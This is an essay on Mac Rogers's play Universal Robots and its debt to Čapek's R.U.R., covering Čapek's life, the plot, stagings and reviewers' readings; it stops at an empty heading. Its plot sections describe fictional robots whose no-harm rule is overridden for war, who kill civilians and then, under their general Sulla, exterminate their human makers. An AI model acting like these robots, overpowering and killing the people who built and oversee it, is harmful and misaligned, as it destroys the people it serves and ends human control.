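# Universal Robots, Mac Rogers's play after Karel Čapek's R.U.R.

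## What did Mac Rogers take from R.U.R. and from Čapek's life?

*Universal Robots*, by the American playwright Mac Rogers, is an alternate history in which a Czechoslovak scientist builds robots in the 1920s, the state sends them to war against Nazi Germany, and the robots later exterminate humanity. The hero, Karel, is a fictional version of the Czech writer Karel Čapek (1890–1938), whose play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot". Rogers workshopped the play in New York in 2007, gave it a full production in 2009 and revived it in 2016. He grew up in North Carolina, studied theatre there and moved to New York, where he founded Gideon Productions with Jordana and Sean Williams, according to *Mac Rogers*, an entry in the playwright database Doollee. Many people know him better for *The Message*, an audio serial from the podcast company Panoply and General Electric, which BroadwayWorld's *Maxamoo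 Releases Special Podcast Interview* (2016) lists among his work.

### Čapek's play

R.U.R. stands for Rossum's Universal Robots, a manufacturing company. Čapek published the play in 1920, and it was first staged in January 1921. His robots are made of flesh rather than metal. According to *RUR*, a study guide from Seton Hill University, the factory processes a chemical substitute for living matter in vats and kneading troughs, then forms the bodies in a stamping mill. The business grew out of the work of two inventors who never appear on stage. Old Rossum wanted to make an artificial man in every detail. Young Rossum wanted cheap labour and left out whatever in a human being had nothing to do with work. In *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*, Jordan quotes Čapek's explanation that the old man hoped to prove God unnecessary, while the young one was "not concerned to prove, but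 to manufacture".

The story begins when Helena Glory, the daughter of a president, arrives at the company's remote island on behalf of a league that wants to free the robots. Domin, the general manager, and his colleagues find the idea absurd because they see robots as appliances. They admit that a robot occasionally throws down its work and gnashes its teeth, but they attribute this to a product defect. Helena thinks it is the first sign of a soul. She marries Domin, stays on the island, and asks Dr. Gall, one of the scientists, to alter some robots so that their souls can develop.

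Ten years later, robots do the world's work and people have almost stopped having children. Radius, one of the robots Gall has altered, has a larger brain than any human. Helena has put him in the library so that he can read everything. He tells her that he wants to have no master and to be master over others. Gall has also made a beautiful but useless robot woman, whom he calls Helena.

Then an altered robot gives the order to exterminate mankind. Helena, whom the men have kept ignorant of the danger, burns Old Rossum's formula, hoping that ending production will stop the world from collapsing. The formula was the only thing the besieged humans had to bargain with. The robots storm the factory and kill everyone except Alquist, the head of construction, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

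Without the formula, though, the robots cannot make any more of themselves. They beg Alquist to rediscover it. Their leader, Damon, offers his own body for dissection and, screaming, orders him to carry on. Alquist fails to rediscover the formula. In the last scene he notices that the robot Helena and a robot called Primus have fallen in love. He threatens to dissect first one and then the other, and each offers to die in the other's place. Alquist names them Adam and Eve and sends them out into the world.

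### The word, the brothers and the Fridays

Čapek's brother Josef, a painter, came up with the word "robot". Čapek told the story in a 1933 newspaper article, which Blackbird's *Inventing Roboti* (2022) gives in English. He had just thought of the play and ran to tell Josef, who was at his easel with a brush in his mouth. Čapek complained that he had no name for the artificial workers. He had considered *laboři*, from the Latin for work, but disliked it. Josef muttered that he should call them *roboti*, and went on painting. The Czech *robota* means forced labour of the kind serfs owed their lords.

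The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Čapek, Karel* notes that Karel wrote almost nothing without his brother Josef before the First World War, and that the two often published as "The Brothers Čapek". After the war they lived in Czechoslovakia, a new republic that emerged from Austria-Hungary in 1918 with the scholar Tomáš Masaryk as its first president. Karel became close to Masaryk and later turned their conversations into a book.

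Čapek also held a kind of open house on Friday afternoons at his home in Prague. About sixty intellectuals, all men, came at one time or another between 1924 and 1938, according to Bílek's *Pátečníci* ("Friday Men"), a Czech study of the participants' memoirs. František Kubka, a writer who attended throughout those years, remembered the group as café society that had moved into a famous author's flat. Rogers seats his characters in a Prague café, which reverses that move. The journalist Ferdinand Peroutka, another regular, recalled that the talk started with literature and drifted more and more towards politics.

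President Masaryk did attend the circle's meetings. Peroutka, who had founded a political weekly with Masaryk's money, introduced him to the group, according to the Hoover Institution's *Ferdinand Peroutka*. A chair that Masaryk used still stands in the house with a mourning ribbon on its back. Čapek's heirs told reporters that nobody has sat in it since he died, according to archiweb's *Praha 10 presented the villa of Karel Čapek*.

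The president who consults playwrights may be the least imaginary part of Rogers's plot, though Helen Shaw joked in *Universal Robots*, her Time Out review of the 2016 revival, that he was a bigger "imaginative stretch" than the androids and the cyborg army. When Čapek wanted a Czech branch of PEN, the international writers' association, he won Masaryk over to the idea, knowing that the project would struggle without state subsidy, according to PEN International's *History of the Czech Centre*. The founders met in a Prague café in February 1925. Rogers's first act, in which writers persuade the president to pay for robots, resembles this episode. Masaryk's successor, Edvard Beneš, also came to Čapek's Friday gatherings, and Čapek invited him to discuss new plays before they opened, according to the Museum of Literature's *Karel Čapek, A Cultural Ambassador*.

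It is harder to tell how much the writers influenced policy. The dramatist František Langer, whom Bílek quotes, denied that the group was a behind-the-scenes brains trust, but thought that the president and the writers exchanged suggestions and that each side took some up. Peroutka said that people greatly exaggerated the importance of the Friday Men. Rogers's real invention is to give such people an official job as the ethics committee that sets limits on the robots. Surreal Time Press' *Frankenstein Upstairs Pre-Game* (2013) identified this as the difficulty and called it "a stretch, but a worthy one".

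The real circle ended when Čapek, its host, died of pneumonia on Christmas Day 1938. Britain and France had abandoned Czechoslovakia to Hitler that year, and Čapek had refused to go into exile, although the Gestapo counted him among its chief enemies in the country. German agents came to arrest him some months later, not knowing he was dead. They arrested his brother Josef in September 1939, and he died in the Bergen-Belsen concentration camp in April 1945. Peroutka spent the war in Buchenwald and Dachau. Rogers gives these people an army to stop the Nazis in time, and anyone who knows how the brothers died will find it hard to wish his characters had refused it.

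### From a corrected R.U.R. to an imaginary Čapek

SFScope's *Universal Robots is intellectually challenging, dark, moving, and gripping* (2009) quotes a statement in which Rogers said that he had liked *R.U.R.*, but that what he disliked in it moved him more. He found it part slapstick and all allegory, with cardboard characters and bad pacing, and he planned an adaptation that would fix these faults. Then he read Ivan Klíma's biography of Čapek and decided that the life was at least as interesting as the plays. He instead wrote a play about "an imaginary Capek", mixing details of the life with plot from *R.U.R.* He kept Čapek's last scene, which he loved, and built the new story to lead to it.

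This change of plan came early. Riccio (2007), reviewing the workshop, already describes the two boldest changes, replacing Josef with a sister and Rossum with a widow. Traces of the first plan still seem to survive in the dialogue. McGovern (2016), in *THIS*, reports that a colleague in the café attacks Čapek and his sister for filling their plays with "solipsistic symbolic cyphers" when they could be writing about actual people. Rogers made nearly the same complaint about *R.U.R.*

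The sister is Josephine, or Jo. Like Josef, she writes with Karel and is a visual artist; OffOffOnline's *What If—Robots?* calls her a sculptor. She also coins "robot", according to CultureCatch's *Universal Robots*, a review of the revival. But she has a second role that Josef never had. Riccio describes how her compassion turns her into an activist for the robots, which is Helena Glory's part in *R.U.R.* Rogers has in effect divided Čapek's Helena between two characters. Jo gets her conscience, while Rogers's Helena keeps her name and her entrance as the eager young woman who arrives among strangers at the start, though she is now the inventor's daughter and has come to find money. This makes for a better quarrel, because the person who pleads for the robots is now Karel's sister, who helped to start the project, rather than a visitor whom the managers can humour and marry.

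Rogers seems to have had more trouble settling on his Rossum, who moved from delusion towards plain ability across the versions. In all of them she is a scientist's widow who carries on his work. Riccio saw a woman who had taken up her husband's experiments in a "maddened state of grief", and in 2009 SFScope described her as quite certain that she was Rossum. In 2016 McGovern called her the real brains of the marriage, and Surreal Time Press' *Gideon Productions' Universal Robots* (2016) noted that she no longer absorbed her husband's identity so openly. As reviewers describe her, she has none of Old Rossum's quarrel with God, and CultureCatch calls her a pure scientist. Rogers gives the religious concerns to Masaryk, a believer who has to decide whether a Christian may pay for such creatures, and who insists that the atheist Karel is a Christian underneath.

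The third big substitution is the play that Karel and Jo have written. *Sci Fi Meets Historical Fiction in 'Universal Robots'* (Sacks, 2016) sums up the premise as the events of *R.U.R.* happening in Čapek's own life, so he cannot also have made them up. The play he and Jo have written instead imagines a country in which every woman bears two children, an artist and a "drudge" who has no ambition and only works (My Entertainment World, 2016). CultureCatch adds that pills taken in pregnancy produce the drudges. The idea is cruder than *R.U.R.*, and it advances the plot by bringing Helena to the café with the news that drudges exist.

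Some of the café regulars also have the names of real people. Rogers turns the journalist Peroutka into a scientist. Salda, a playwright in the play, shares a surname with F. X. Šalda, a Czech author whose work the real Peroutka wrote about. Reviewers name no model for Vaclavek, the communist, but Bílek quotes the novelist Karel Poláček, who counted one card-carrying communist among the Friday Men. Vaclavek's taunt that Karel is the president's puppet also has a basis in Čapek's life. Čapek's niece remembered that the public took his friends for supporters of "the Castle", the political camp around Masaryk.

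| | *R.U.R.* or history | *Universal Robots* | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place and time | An island factory, around the year 2000 | A Prague café and a laboratory, from the early 1920s | CultureCatch |
| Who pays for the robots | A private company | The Czechoslovak state | Sacks |
| Čapek's co-writer | His brother Josef, a painter | His sister Jo, a sculptor | OffOffOnline |
| Rossum | Two men, already dead | A widow continuing her husband's work | Riccio |
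| Helena | A campaigner for the robots | The inventor's daughter | My Entertainment World |
| Radius | An altered robot who hates his makers | The first fully working robot, with a dead waiter's face | Surreal Time Press |
| Sulla | The manager's robot secretary | The robots' general | Sacks |
| Last human alive | Alquist, a builder | Jo | Surreal Time Press |
| Ending | A robot "Adam and Eve" | Kept | My Entertainment World |

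Rogers took Rossum, Helena, Radius and Sulla from *R.U.R.*, along with the single survivor and the pair of lovers at the end. He changed the middle more. *R.U.R.* has no Masaryk, Hitler or sister, and its managers never sit down to write rules for what they are making. Reviewers disagree about how much of Čapek is left. Surreal Time Press plainly understated the borrowing when it said that Rogers had taken only the idea of robots and the facts of Čapek's life. My Entertainment World undersold Rogers's changes to the middle when it found the plot so close to *R.U.R.* that it rejected the programme's description of the play as "an original speculative drama".

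Rogers's view of the ending is closer to Čapek's than that of many of the play's first critics. They tended to read *R.U.R.* as pessimistic, perhaps because the early English version cut the last act heavily. This disappointed Čapek, who thought he had written a partly comic play that ended with faith that humanity would survive in another form.

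## What happens in the play, from the Prague café to the last human death?

The play opens with the ensemble chanting that they tell this story so that they never forget it or grow complacent, and so that "life shall never again perish from the Earth". Caster (2016), in Show Showdown's *Universal Robots*, quotes these lines and describes the play as a pageant, part theatre and part religious ceremony. The audience has not yet learned that the chanting figures are robots, that the year is 2009, or that the last human died in 1971.

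Rogers's script appeared in the anthology *Plays and Playwrights 2008*, according to Upcoming's *Universal Robots* (2009), an events listing. The full text doesn't seem to be online, so most people can learn the story only from reviews. The reviewers differ on some details, partly because Rogers revised the script between productions and partly because many of them tried not to give away the ending.

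### From the café to the bomb

After the chant, the actors become a group of friends in Prague, a few years after the First World War. Karel and Jo meet the others every Friday in a café without a name. Vaclavek is the communist, Salda writes plays, and Peroutka is the only scientist. Radosh is their waiter, though CultureCatch calls him the owner. According to SFScope, he knows he cannot keep up with the conversation and is happy just to hear it. Jo is fond of him, but no relationship develops.

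The friends argue about whether art has any value, whether there is a God, whether communism is fairer than democracy, and whether killing thousands can ever be worth it if millions will live better afterwards. They face that last question in earnest in the rest of the play. Go See Show's podcast page *Mac Rogers and Sean Williams of "Universal Robots"* quotes a lighter exchange, in which one character sneers at the idea that theatre should be fun and another replies that there is no point in having rigging over a stage "if you're not going to dangle a god".

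President Masaryk sometimes joins them. He believes that government should be a form of Christian charity, but his own government has massacred its opponents, and in one scene Vaclavek argues with him about it. According to CultureCatch, Masaryk defends himself by saying he knows a socialist revolution would begin the same way. McGovern thought this one of the remarkable scenes of the first act. It also matters to the plot, because it shows early on that the gentle, devout president will kill to protect his republic.

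On one of these evenings the conversation turns to the worry that the new country has too many artists and gets too little useful work done. Karel and Jo respond with a play called *The Drudges*. Reviewers describe its premise slightly differently. In Caster's version, a woman may not give birth to an artist until she has produced a drudge. Inverse's *'Universal Robots' Imagines a World Where Robots Take Over, but Slowly* describes a pill that removes ambition, so that each family can raise one drudge for every dreamer. These accounts are roughly consistent if the pill makes the drudges and the state requires one for each artist.

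It is less clear what Karel and Jo meant by the play. SFScope took it to be about the need for a working class, while Harrison (2009), in TheaterOnline's *Universal Robots*, remembered it as being about a utopia that goes tragically wrong. If Harrison is right, Karel is about to ignore the warning in his own play.

The friends are toasting the success of *The Drudges* when Helena, who has seen it and admires Karel, comes in pushing a wooden wheelchair. The figure in it has a white cloth over its head, and CultureCatch compares it to Hamm, the blind master who sits in a chair throughout Samuel Beckett's *Endgame*. The friends take the figure for a corpse and then for a doll. Then it gets up and moves by itself, according to the theatre's press release, which the blog post *Rock On, Mac Rogers* (2008) reprints. Helena asks them, "what if you could have Drudges that aren't human beings?" The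 press release dates the invention to 1921, the year Čapek's play premiered.

She has brought her machine to a table of playwrights because her mother needs money and they know the president. The friends agree to visit the laboratory. Gardner (2018) recounts in *"Universal Robots" Mesmerizes, at Quantum Dragon, S.F.* that Rossum promises them better models there, which will work tirelessly at the jobs nobody wants. Harrison compares the automaton to a hammer or a car, since it has no more awareness than they do, so the friends can have the drudges of their play without degrading any human being. However, Rossum wants funds only from the right people.

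Jamespeak's *Universal Robots Revised and Revisited* (2009), a blog post by someone who had also seen the workshop, explains why Karel finds it so hard to refuse Rossum. Helping her may start something that neither he nor the president can control, but refusing would mean admitting that all his talk of changing society was only talk. Karel helps her. According to the arts blog J.B. Spins, he and Peroutka persuade Masaryk, who has religious doubts and puts the sceptical Jo on the ethics committee to balance their enthusiasm.

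Masaryk's money comes with conditions. The robots must harm no one, and working people must keep their jobs, as My Entertainment World reports. The committee also agrees that nobody will use robots for war. Peroutka goes to work with Rossum and mass production begins. Rossum does keep one secret, at least in the San Francisco production of 2018. The robots need a serum to run, and only she knows the formula, according to Berkshire Fine Arts' *Universal Robots by Mac Rogers* (2018). This looks like a descendant of the formula that Helena burns in *R.U.R.*

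Then a revolutionary blows up the café with Radosh inside. The attack is supposedly on behalf of the workers, but its victim is the man who served the intellectuals their drinks. The bombing must be the act of political terrorism that J.B. Spins places at the climax of the first act. Neither J.B. Spins nor Jamespeak identifies the bomber, though Vaclavek is the only revolutionary the reviewers describe.

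### Robots at home and at war

Rogers jumps ahead in time over the interval, and the robots become part of ordinary life. He shows much of this in short scenes where customers read out letters they have sent to Karel and Jo. Judging by the audience when Sacks saw the play, the funniest is from a woman whose husband now has a robot to do his job. She cannot understand why he is still not writing the novel he always talked about. Another letter is from a paedophile asking for a robot shaped like a child. CultureCatch's reviewer thought the question this raises could probably fill a two-hour play of its own.

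Other citizens praise the robots' work in homes and on building sites but find their empty eyes and stilted speech unpleasant, Inverse reports, so the makers improve them. People begin to have sex with robots, and couples whose families have broken up get robot children. Robots also start to take jobs from people who had wanted only a holiday. One of Masaryk's two conditions is therefore no longer met even before anyone proposes a war, but nobody seems to stop production because of it.

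The machines change from faceless mannequins into something close to people. Jo had made a cast of Radosh's face, and the first fully working robot, Radius, wears it. She spends much of the second act trying to get affection from him. In one scene she asks whether he can embrace her. He confirms that he can and asks, "Do you wish to enact this scenario?" OffOffOnline's *Resistance is Futile*, a review of the 2009 production, found the line hilarious. Jamespeak, writing about the same production, called these scenes heartbreaking.

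Karel has meanwhile given up writing plays because advising the president takes all his time. He and Helena have become a couple, although My Entertainment World described their relationship in the 2016 production as feeling like an afterthought. The old friends now meet in a sort of bunker at the robot works, where they direct the upheavals they used to daydream about. Jo keeps asking questions after Karel has started to supply answers, and brother and sister drift apart.

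Karel introduces the American visitor, Bernard Baruch. Baruch was a real financier who advised several presidents, and in the play Franklin Roosevelt has sent him to Prague. According to SFScope, he can either take the secret of the robots home or persuade the Czechoslovaks to build enough robots themselves to turn back the Nazis. Baruch is Jewish and pleads for other Jews as well as for his government. The committee has ruled out what he is asking for, but Masaryk and Karel find a way to justify it, and the makers override the no-harm rule.

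None of the reviews dates the invasion that follows. Roosevelt took office in March 1933, and the real Masaryk resigned in December 1935. If Rogers kept to both dates, the robots march some years before Germany invaded any country. But the play is alternate history, so he may have kept Masaryk in office longer, and Inverse places the story in the 1940s.

The sources also disagree about who attacks whom. Block (2016), in *Siri Army*, describes robots fighting at the front to keep the Nazis from occupying the country, which makes the war sound defensive. Sacks has the Czechoslovaks trying to defeat Germany before Hitler's planned genocide can begin, and Surreal Time Press calls the attack pre-emptive. Most of the evidence favours a preventive war, which makes the moral problem sharper because the humans order killing to stop something that has not happened yet.

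The robots win, killing soldiers, women and children. Officially, the robots have "contained" them. OffOffOnline concluded in 2009 that Baruch and Masaryk had traded one genocide for another. The victory makes Czechoslovakia the strongest power in the world, and for a short time the country is safe.

### The end of humanity

The soldiers come home, including Radius, who is badly damaged by what he has been through. The robots now know that they can overpower their makers, and they do so under their general, Sulla. Gardner recalled the cold, calculating logic of Sulla's argument for getting rid of humankind. CultureCatch would disclose only that the robots are "too much of a success", and most other reviewers also avoid revealing what happens to Karel, Helena and Rossum.

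Surreal Time Press identifies Jo as the last human alive, so the death in 1971 must be hers. If she is about as old as the real Karel Čapek, she dies at around eighty. Dreskin (2016) estimated that the main story covers about three decades from the end of the First World War. If so, Jo may have lived among the robots for twenty years after they killed everyone else.

She spends at least part of that time teaching. She wants the robots to honour the memory of human culture, and she has them put on a play. McGovern reports that Jo had wanted the robots to remain a work of art rather than a product of science. In a way this happens, since no humans are left to buy them.

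As in *R.U.R.*, a pair of robots then turn out to be a new Adam and Eve who can populate the earth. My Entertainment World mentions them but doesn't name them. Rogers kept the scene because he loved it, but his plot also needs it because the early robots cannot reproduce. If the serum was still Rossum's secret when she died, they had no obvious way to survive until 2009. The chant about life never again perishing from the earth may therefore refer to the robots' own narrow escape as much as to the death of humanity.

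The audience hears Jo's voice once more at the end. McGovern admired how Rogers managed this but declined to spoil it. Sacks thought the ending "somewhat happy" and noted that the play could have stopped at many earlier points. Ending with the massacre would have made it simpler and gloomier. Harrison praised the actual ending, which made him wonder what being human means.

### A play performed by robots

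Robots tell the story in a ceremony they perform every year, and the audience is watching the 2009 performance. The actor who plays Radosh and Radius is playing a robot who plays a waiter and then another robot. A narrator called One leads the ceremony. Riccio, who saw the workshop in 2007, pointed out that this narrator lets Rogers return to earlier events and cut short any scene that would otherwise run too long.

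In the New York productions of 2009 and 2016, the same actor played One, the narrator, and Sulla, the robot general who led the extermination, so the audience heard about the extermination from the actor who played its leader. According to Surreal Time Press, Nikki Andrews-Ojo, who had both parts in 2016, often switched between the narrator's even tone and the general's bark in a single breath. In San Francisco in 2018, Ellie MacBride played Sulla and Vaclavek, which instead connected the extermination with the café, where Vaclavek had argued for revolution and the friends had debated how many deaths a better world is worth.

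Some spectators understand all this sooner than others. OffOffOnline wrote in 2016 that people do not at first know that the chanting ensemble are robots, and that they make sense of it when the chant returns later. Helen Shaw, reviewing the revival for Time Out, noticed hints throughout that humanity had already lost. McGovern expected devoted science-fiction fans to guess the twist and enjoy it anyway. Many people in 2009 must have known the outcome beforehand, because the theatre advertised the play with the lines "The year is 2009. The last human being died in 1971." Rogers can hardly have been relying on the outcome as a surprise, but the chant's return can still change who the audience thinks is mourning.

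Reviewers have disagreed about whether the device is worthwhile. In 2009, OffOffOnline's critic called it the script's one possible weakness. The critic thought that the cast's frequent breaks to chant or comment on the action worked only some of the time, and that Karel's story was compelling enough on its own. Seven years later, Shaw made a similar complaint, that the interruptions slowed the play down.

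In 2013, the critic who had objected to the frame in 2009 wrote for Surreal Time Press that he now found it charming and even touching, because it showed that the robots had learned to value an artist's view of history and so extended Karel's role in the story. But he was remembering the 2009 production, and interruptions are much less annoying in memory than during a performance, so he did not really answer his original objection.

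Still, his second thoughts seem closer to the play Rogers wrote. Jo's last act is to teach the robots to perform, and without the frame the audience would never see whether they had learned anything from her. Sacks similarly changed her mind in a single evening, finding the narrator's interjections a little distracting at first but vital by the end.

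## Why do the robots turn on the people who made them?

Most of the rules that the ethics committee writes for the robots have nothing to do with violence. Inverse gives the longest list. The robots may not see colour or texture, understand language or reproduce. They speak only to confirm an order, and always in the third person. They have no sex, and people who call one "he" or "she" get a scolding. OffOffOnline adds that they may not say "I". Then comes the no-harm rule, under which a robot obeys every command except a command to hurt a human being. (The ban on understanding language presumably means conversation, since a robot that understood nothing couldn't take orders.)

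The odder rules are meant to keep people from mistaking a robot for a person. Robots are "tools in human shape, nothing more", and owners are more likely to remember this if the tool never refers to itself. Karel defends this way of talking to the end. CultureCatch found that it works on the audience too, "at least until it doesn't". In the 2007 workshop, Radius recited the rules himself, with what Riccio called eerie precision.

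But the speech rules govern only how a robot sounds. A robot forbidden to say "I" could still develop a self, and the ban would make the committee slower to notice.

### Sight, speech, pain and learning

The makers have a sensible reason for every upgrade. Letting the robots see and converse pleases customers and takes only a simple change. The makers add pain so that the robots will take better care of themselves. They have the robots learn how to learn so that nobody has to teach them. Inverse points out that each improvement also lets the robots do more kinds of work, which is why people wanted them in the first place. Caster describes the route to disaster as "tiny innocent step by tiny innocent step".

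National pride and fear also discourage a pause. Czechoslovakia is small and new, and Sacks notes that richer countries are trying to copy Rossum's formula, so pausing would mean losing the lead. Gardner thought that Peroutka, the scientist among the friends, let love of his country overwhelm ordinary human sympathy.

The upgrades undo most of what the committee set out to do. Better senses and speech make the robots less strange, and pain gives them something to avoid. Once the robots can learn, their makers no longer decide everything they know. Harrison reports that they learn far faster than the people who built them and are soon almost indistinguishable from humans. According to Inverse, nobody can find a good enough reason to stop the upgrades as long as the no-harm rule holds. The committee started with a set of precautions and now depends on that rule alone, the one a government at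 war would most like to remove.

The no-harm rule protects only people, so it gives the committee no grounds to refuse the man who writes asking for a child-shaped robot. The members have to decide whether the request is wrong in itself and whether a robot that feels pain could be a victim.

Jo, the committee's sceptic, did as much as anyone to make the robots seem human by giving the first working one the face of a man she had loved. She saw it as a person despite the rule about pronouns. Her protests against what Riccio calls "virtual slavery" fail because the men who run the republic listen only to Peroutka's romantic view of science and Masaryk's hard-headed view of power.

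### Baruch's argument

The American envoy Bernard Baruch asks the committee to break its own ban on robot soldiers. Pieced together from the reviews, his case runs roughly like this:

1. Hitler is going to murder the Jews and overrun his neighbours.
2. Czechoslovakia can never match his army with human soldiers.
3. Robots could defeat him, but only if their makers override the no-harm rule.
4. Keeping the rule matters less than saving millions of lives.

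So the makers should override it.

This is a better argument than the one the friends used to have in the café, about killing thousands so that millions could live better. Baruch wants to keep people alive, and he proposes to kill an enemy army. OffOffOnline praised Ridley Parson, who played him in 2009, for bringing humanity to the part and facing its moral implications, though Jamespeak saw a cocky consultant in the same performance.

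Viewers are in a poor position to judge him, because they know about the Holocaust. Sacks thinks the override stays interesting because "everyone knows exactly what is at stake if they say no". That is true of the audience, but not of the characters. They know that German Jews are already suffering and fear that their own turn will come, but they cannot know about the death camps, since Germany did not begin the systematic murder of Europe's Jews until 1941. Baruch is asking the Czechoslovaks to start a war based on a forecast, and a viewer who feels sure of saying yes might imagine hearing the same forecast from a foreign adviser about some other country.

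His forecast is correct, however, so the characters' ignorance of the Holocaust does not ruin them. The trouble comes from Baruch's assumption that the robots will kill only the people they have to kill and then stop. Under the no-harm rule, robots never had to tell a soldier from a child, because the rule protected both. Once that rule is gone, somebody has to give them a more precise one, and no reviewer mentions one. The robots efficiently kill civilians along with soldiers.

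Efficiency may be more basic to the robots than the no-harm rule was. Inverse calls efficiency their "prime directive", whereas Harrison uses the same phrase for the no-harm rule. If Inverse is right, the no-harm rule only restrained a more basic directive, and the override removed that restraint.

OffOffOnline's verdict that one genocide had replaced another may be too strong for the German campaign alone, since the reviews give no number of dead and don't say whether the robots meant to destroy the Germans as a people. But Baruch's argument rests on counting lives, and German civilians belong in the count. Once the robots kill everyone, including the Jews he wanted to save, his argument fails on that count. McGovern writes that the twentieth century in the play stays "just as bloody" as the real one, which understates the killing, since no people are left at the end. SFScope is more accurate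 in judging the horrors that the characters create far worse than those they avert.

The robots' makers had at least seen enough danger to rule out robot soldiers in advance. Masaryk had also reasoned this way before, when he killed his opponents to save the republic. Gardner felt torn between the president's lofty sentiments and his brutal actions. My Entertainment World complained that Masaryk never seems to wrestle with his choices, so each mention of his Christianity prompted the question "so what?" If that critic is right, Rogers has weakened the scene, because a decision this bad is interesting only if a decent man finds it hard to make.

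### Radius learns to say "I"

Radius first speaks in what Surreal Time Press calls an electronic bark, and his vocabulary grows slowly during the play. In their early scenes together, Jo looks for Radosh, the dead waiter, in Radius, who is only waiting for instructions. Shaw calls this a Pygmalion romance, after the sculptor in the Greek myth who falls in love with his own statue. The comparison suits Jo because she made Radius's face. But Pygmalion's statue comes to life because a goddess answers his prayer, while product improvements and a war contribute a good deal to Radius's awakening.

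Sacks observes that their relationship carries the second act, much as Jo's quarrel with Karel carries the first. OffOffOnline's reviewer of the revival saw it as raising the question of whether a person's humanity lies in the flesh or in the soul. Jo has only a copy of the flesh, and she still responds to it. Block found the romance too guarded and thought that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, had more personality than Radius. Some flatness suits a robot under the committee's rules, but it would be a serious fault in the later scenes, where Radius has to fall apart.

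Radius comes back from Germany with what several reviewers compare to post-traumatic stress disorder. My Entertainment World describes him as unable to get over the suffering of his fellow robots or to understand their "death". The robots in *R.U.R.* don't have this difficulty at first. In the English version of Čapek's play, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), a visitor asks the robot secretary Sulla what would happen to her in the dissecting room. "I should cease to move," she answers, and she is willing to go. Radius has seen other robots cease to move and cannot accept it as she does. McGovern called Jason Howard's performance a harrowing portrayal of a trauma that is "only new to him".

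In a tense scene of self-awareness at the climax, Radius says "I, Robot", the title of Isaac Asimov's book. My Entertainment World's critic called this a blatant reference to Asimov, while noting that Eando Binder had used the title earlier for a short story. It probably is a reference, but the robot's use of "I" should matter more, because the committee had forbidden the word and the robots have spoken in the third person all evening.

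Radius's suffering gives the robots one motive for revolt, and Sulla's cold logic gives them another. McGovern describes the human factor as an impurity that the robots judge. The two motives are compatible. CultureCatch compares the soldiers, whom the state uses and discards, with the play's other labourers, and such treatment would give even a calculating robot a grievance. The robots can act on it because the override has taught them that they can kill people, and they still know this when they come home.

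The robots may also have learned from humans to strike first. Baruch had persuaded the committee that it is right to attack a dangerous people before it does its worst, and a robot general could apply that principle to humanity. No reviewer reports that Sulla mentions this precedent, but CultureCatch's reviewer noted that the café arguments about whether history has to move by violence have parallels late in the play. Solis, in StageBuddy's *Review: Universal Robots* (2016), counted the robots' merciless need to kill those in their way among their most human qualities.

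### Asimov's laws and a robot's grief

My Entertainment World's critic enjoyed the play but thought that much of what was good in it came from other writers. The critic complained, for example, that the robots' rules copy the three laws of robotics that Asimov proposed in 1942. Under those laws, a robot may not harm a human or allow one to come to harm, must obey orders unless they involve harming a human, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two duties.

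The no-harm rule and the duty to obey plainly resemble Asimov's laws. Asimov designed those laws to prevent the kind of thing that happens in *R.U.R.*, so a writer who puts such a rule into a new version of the play can hardly avoid echoing him. The critic also traced the robots' sense of pain to Asimov's law of self-protection, but Čapek published that idea 22 years before Asimov's laws. In Čapek's opening act, Dr. Gall explains that a robot will put its hand into a machine or smash its head because nothing hurts. He is therefore making pain nerves, "for industrial reasons", as an automatic protection against damage. When Helena asks whether the robots will be happier when they feel pain, he replies, "On the contrary," but adds that they will be technically more perfect.

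Asimov's laws also contain nothing like the ban on "I". The critic's own summary of the no-harm rule is that robots cannot harm humans "unless re-programmed to do so", and Rogers builds his plot on that exception. The other half of Asimov's first law requires robots to keep people from coming to harm, but the reviews mention no such duty in Rogers's version. Baruch is in effect asking for that duty when he wants the robots to prevent a massacre, which they can do only if they give up the ban on killing.

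The critic's other complaint is harder to answer. If robots act on programming and logic, and pain is only an alarm that helps them survive, nothing explains Radius's grief except that it is convenient for the plot.

The play does supply some of what is missing. By the critic's own account the robots must avoid harm to other robots as well as to themselves, and they recognise pain in order to relieve it. A battlefield covered with broken robots would set off that alarm again and again, with no way for Radius to switch it off. He also learns, so his behaviour after years among people need not be anything that Rossum wrote into him. His body may matter too. McGovern says that the robots are really a genetically engineered drone class, and if they are living tissue, as in Čapek, a damaged mind seems less far-fetched than it would in a machine. (Other reviewers call them androids or automata,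 and the electronic bark suggests a machine.)

All this makes it believable that Radius would come back damaged, but it doesn't fully explain why he mourns. An alarm that cannot stop might produce panic, or a robot that refuses to move, and SFScope admired how Howard played a malfunctioning robot. To mourn, Radius has to care about a particular robot when it can no longer be helped, and nothing in the reviews shows where he learned to do that. He probably learned it from Jo, because he has spent many scenes with her and she cannot let go of a dead man. OffOffOnline's 2009 critic, though, found his whole progress from faceless mannequin to traumatised soldier believable. The complaint weakens Radius's story more than it weakens the revolt, which could go ahead on Sulla's reasoning alone.

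### Two revolts

In *R.U.R.*, the robots revolt because of a change that Helena and Dr. Gall intend as a kindness and keep secret from his colleagues. According to the synopsis printed with the 1923 text, Gall alters only a few hundred robots, but they are enough to provide ringleaders. Nobody has to lift a ban on killing, because people have long used robots as soldiers. The robots also far outnumber people.

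The company sells robots as cheap labor. One manager boasts that a robot costs three-quarters of a cent an hour, including food, and that any factory that doesn't buy robots will fail. Alquist, the builder, objects that every worker in the world will lose his job. Domin, the general manager, agrees and looks forward to it, since nobody will then have to work. In *Why Do Robots Rebel?*, the historian Higbie (2012) treats *R.U.R.* as a play about workers' revolution, and Shaw drew the same parallel.

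Rogers keeps some of this, as Jo's protest against slavery shows. But nobody in his play sets out to give the robots feelings, which seem to be a side effect of practical improvements. An elected president and his ethics advisers carry out the decisive act publicly and officially, for a cause most of the audience would support. Čapek's Helena acts out of pity for the robots, whereas Masaryk and Karel act at least partly out of pity for human beings, which makes them harder to blame but no less responsible.

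J.B. Spins' *On Stage* (2009) described the play as consistent with Čapek's distrust of all attempts to create a New Man, which always seem to end in death for the old one. This fits the first act, with its drudges and its plans to free everyone for art, better than it fits the override, because Baruch has no new man in mind and only wants to stop Hitler, who wanted to create one.

The robots also leave different people alive in the two plays. Alquist survives in Čapek's, while Jo outlives everyone else in Rogers's. The reviews don't explain why she does. She had taken the robots' side, which may be reason enough, but she is also a sculptor and, like Alquist, works with her hands.

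## How has the play been staged and judged?

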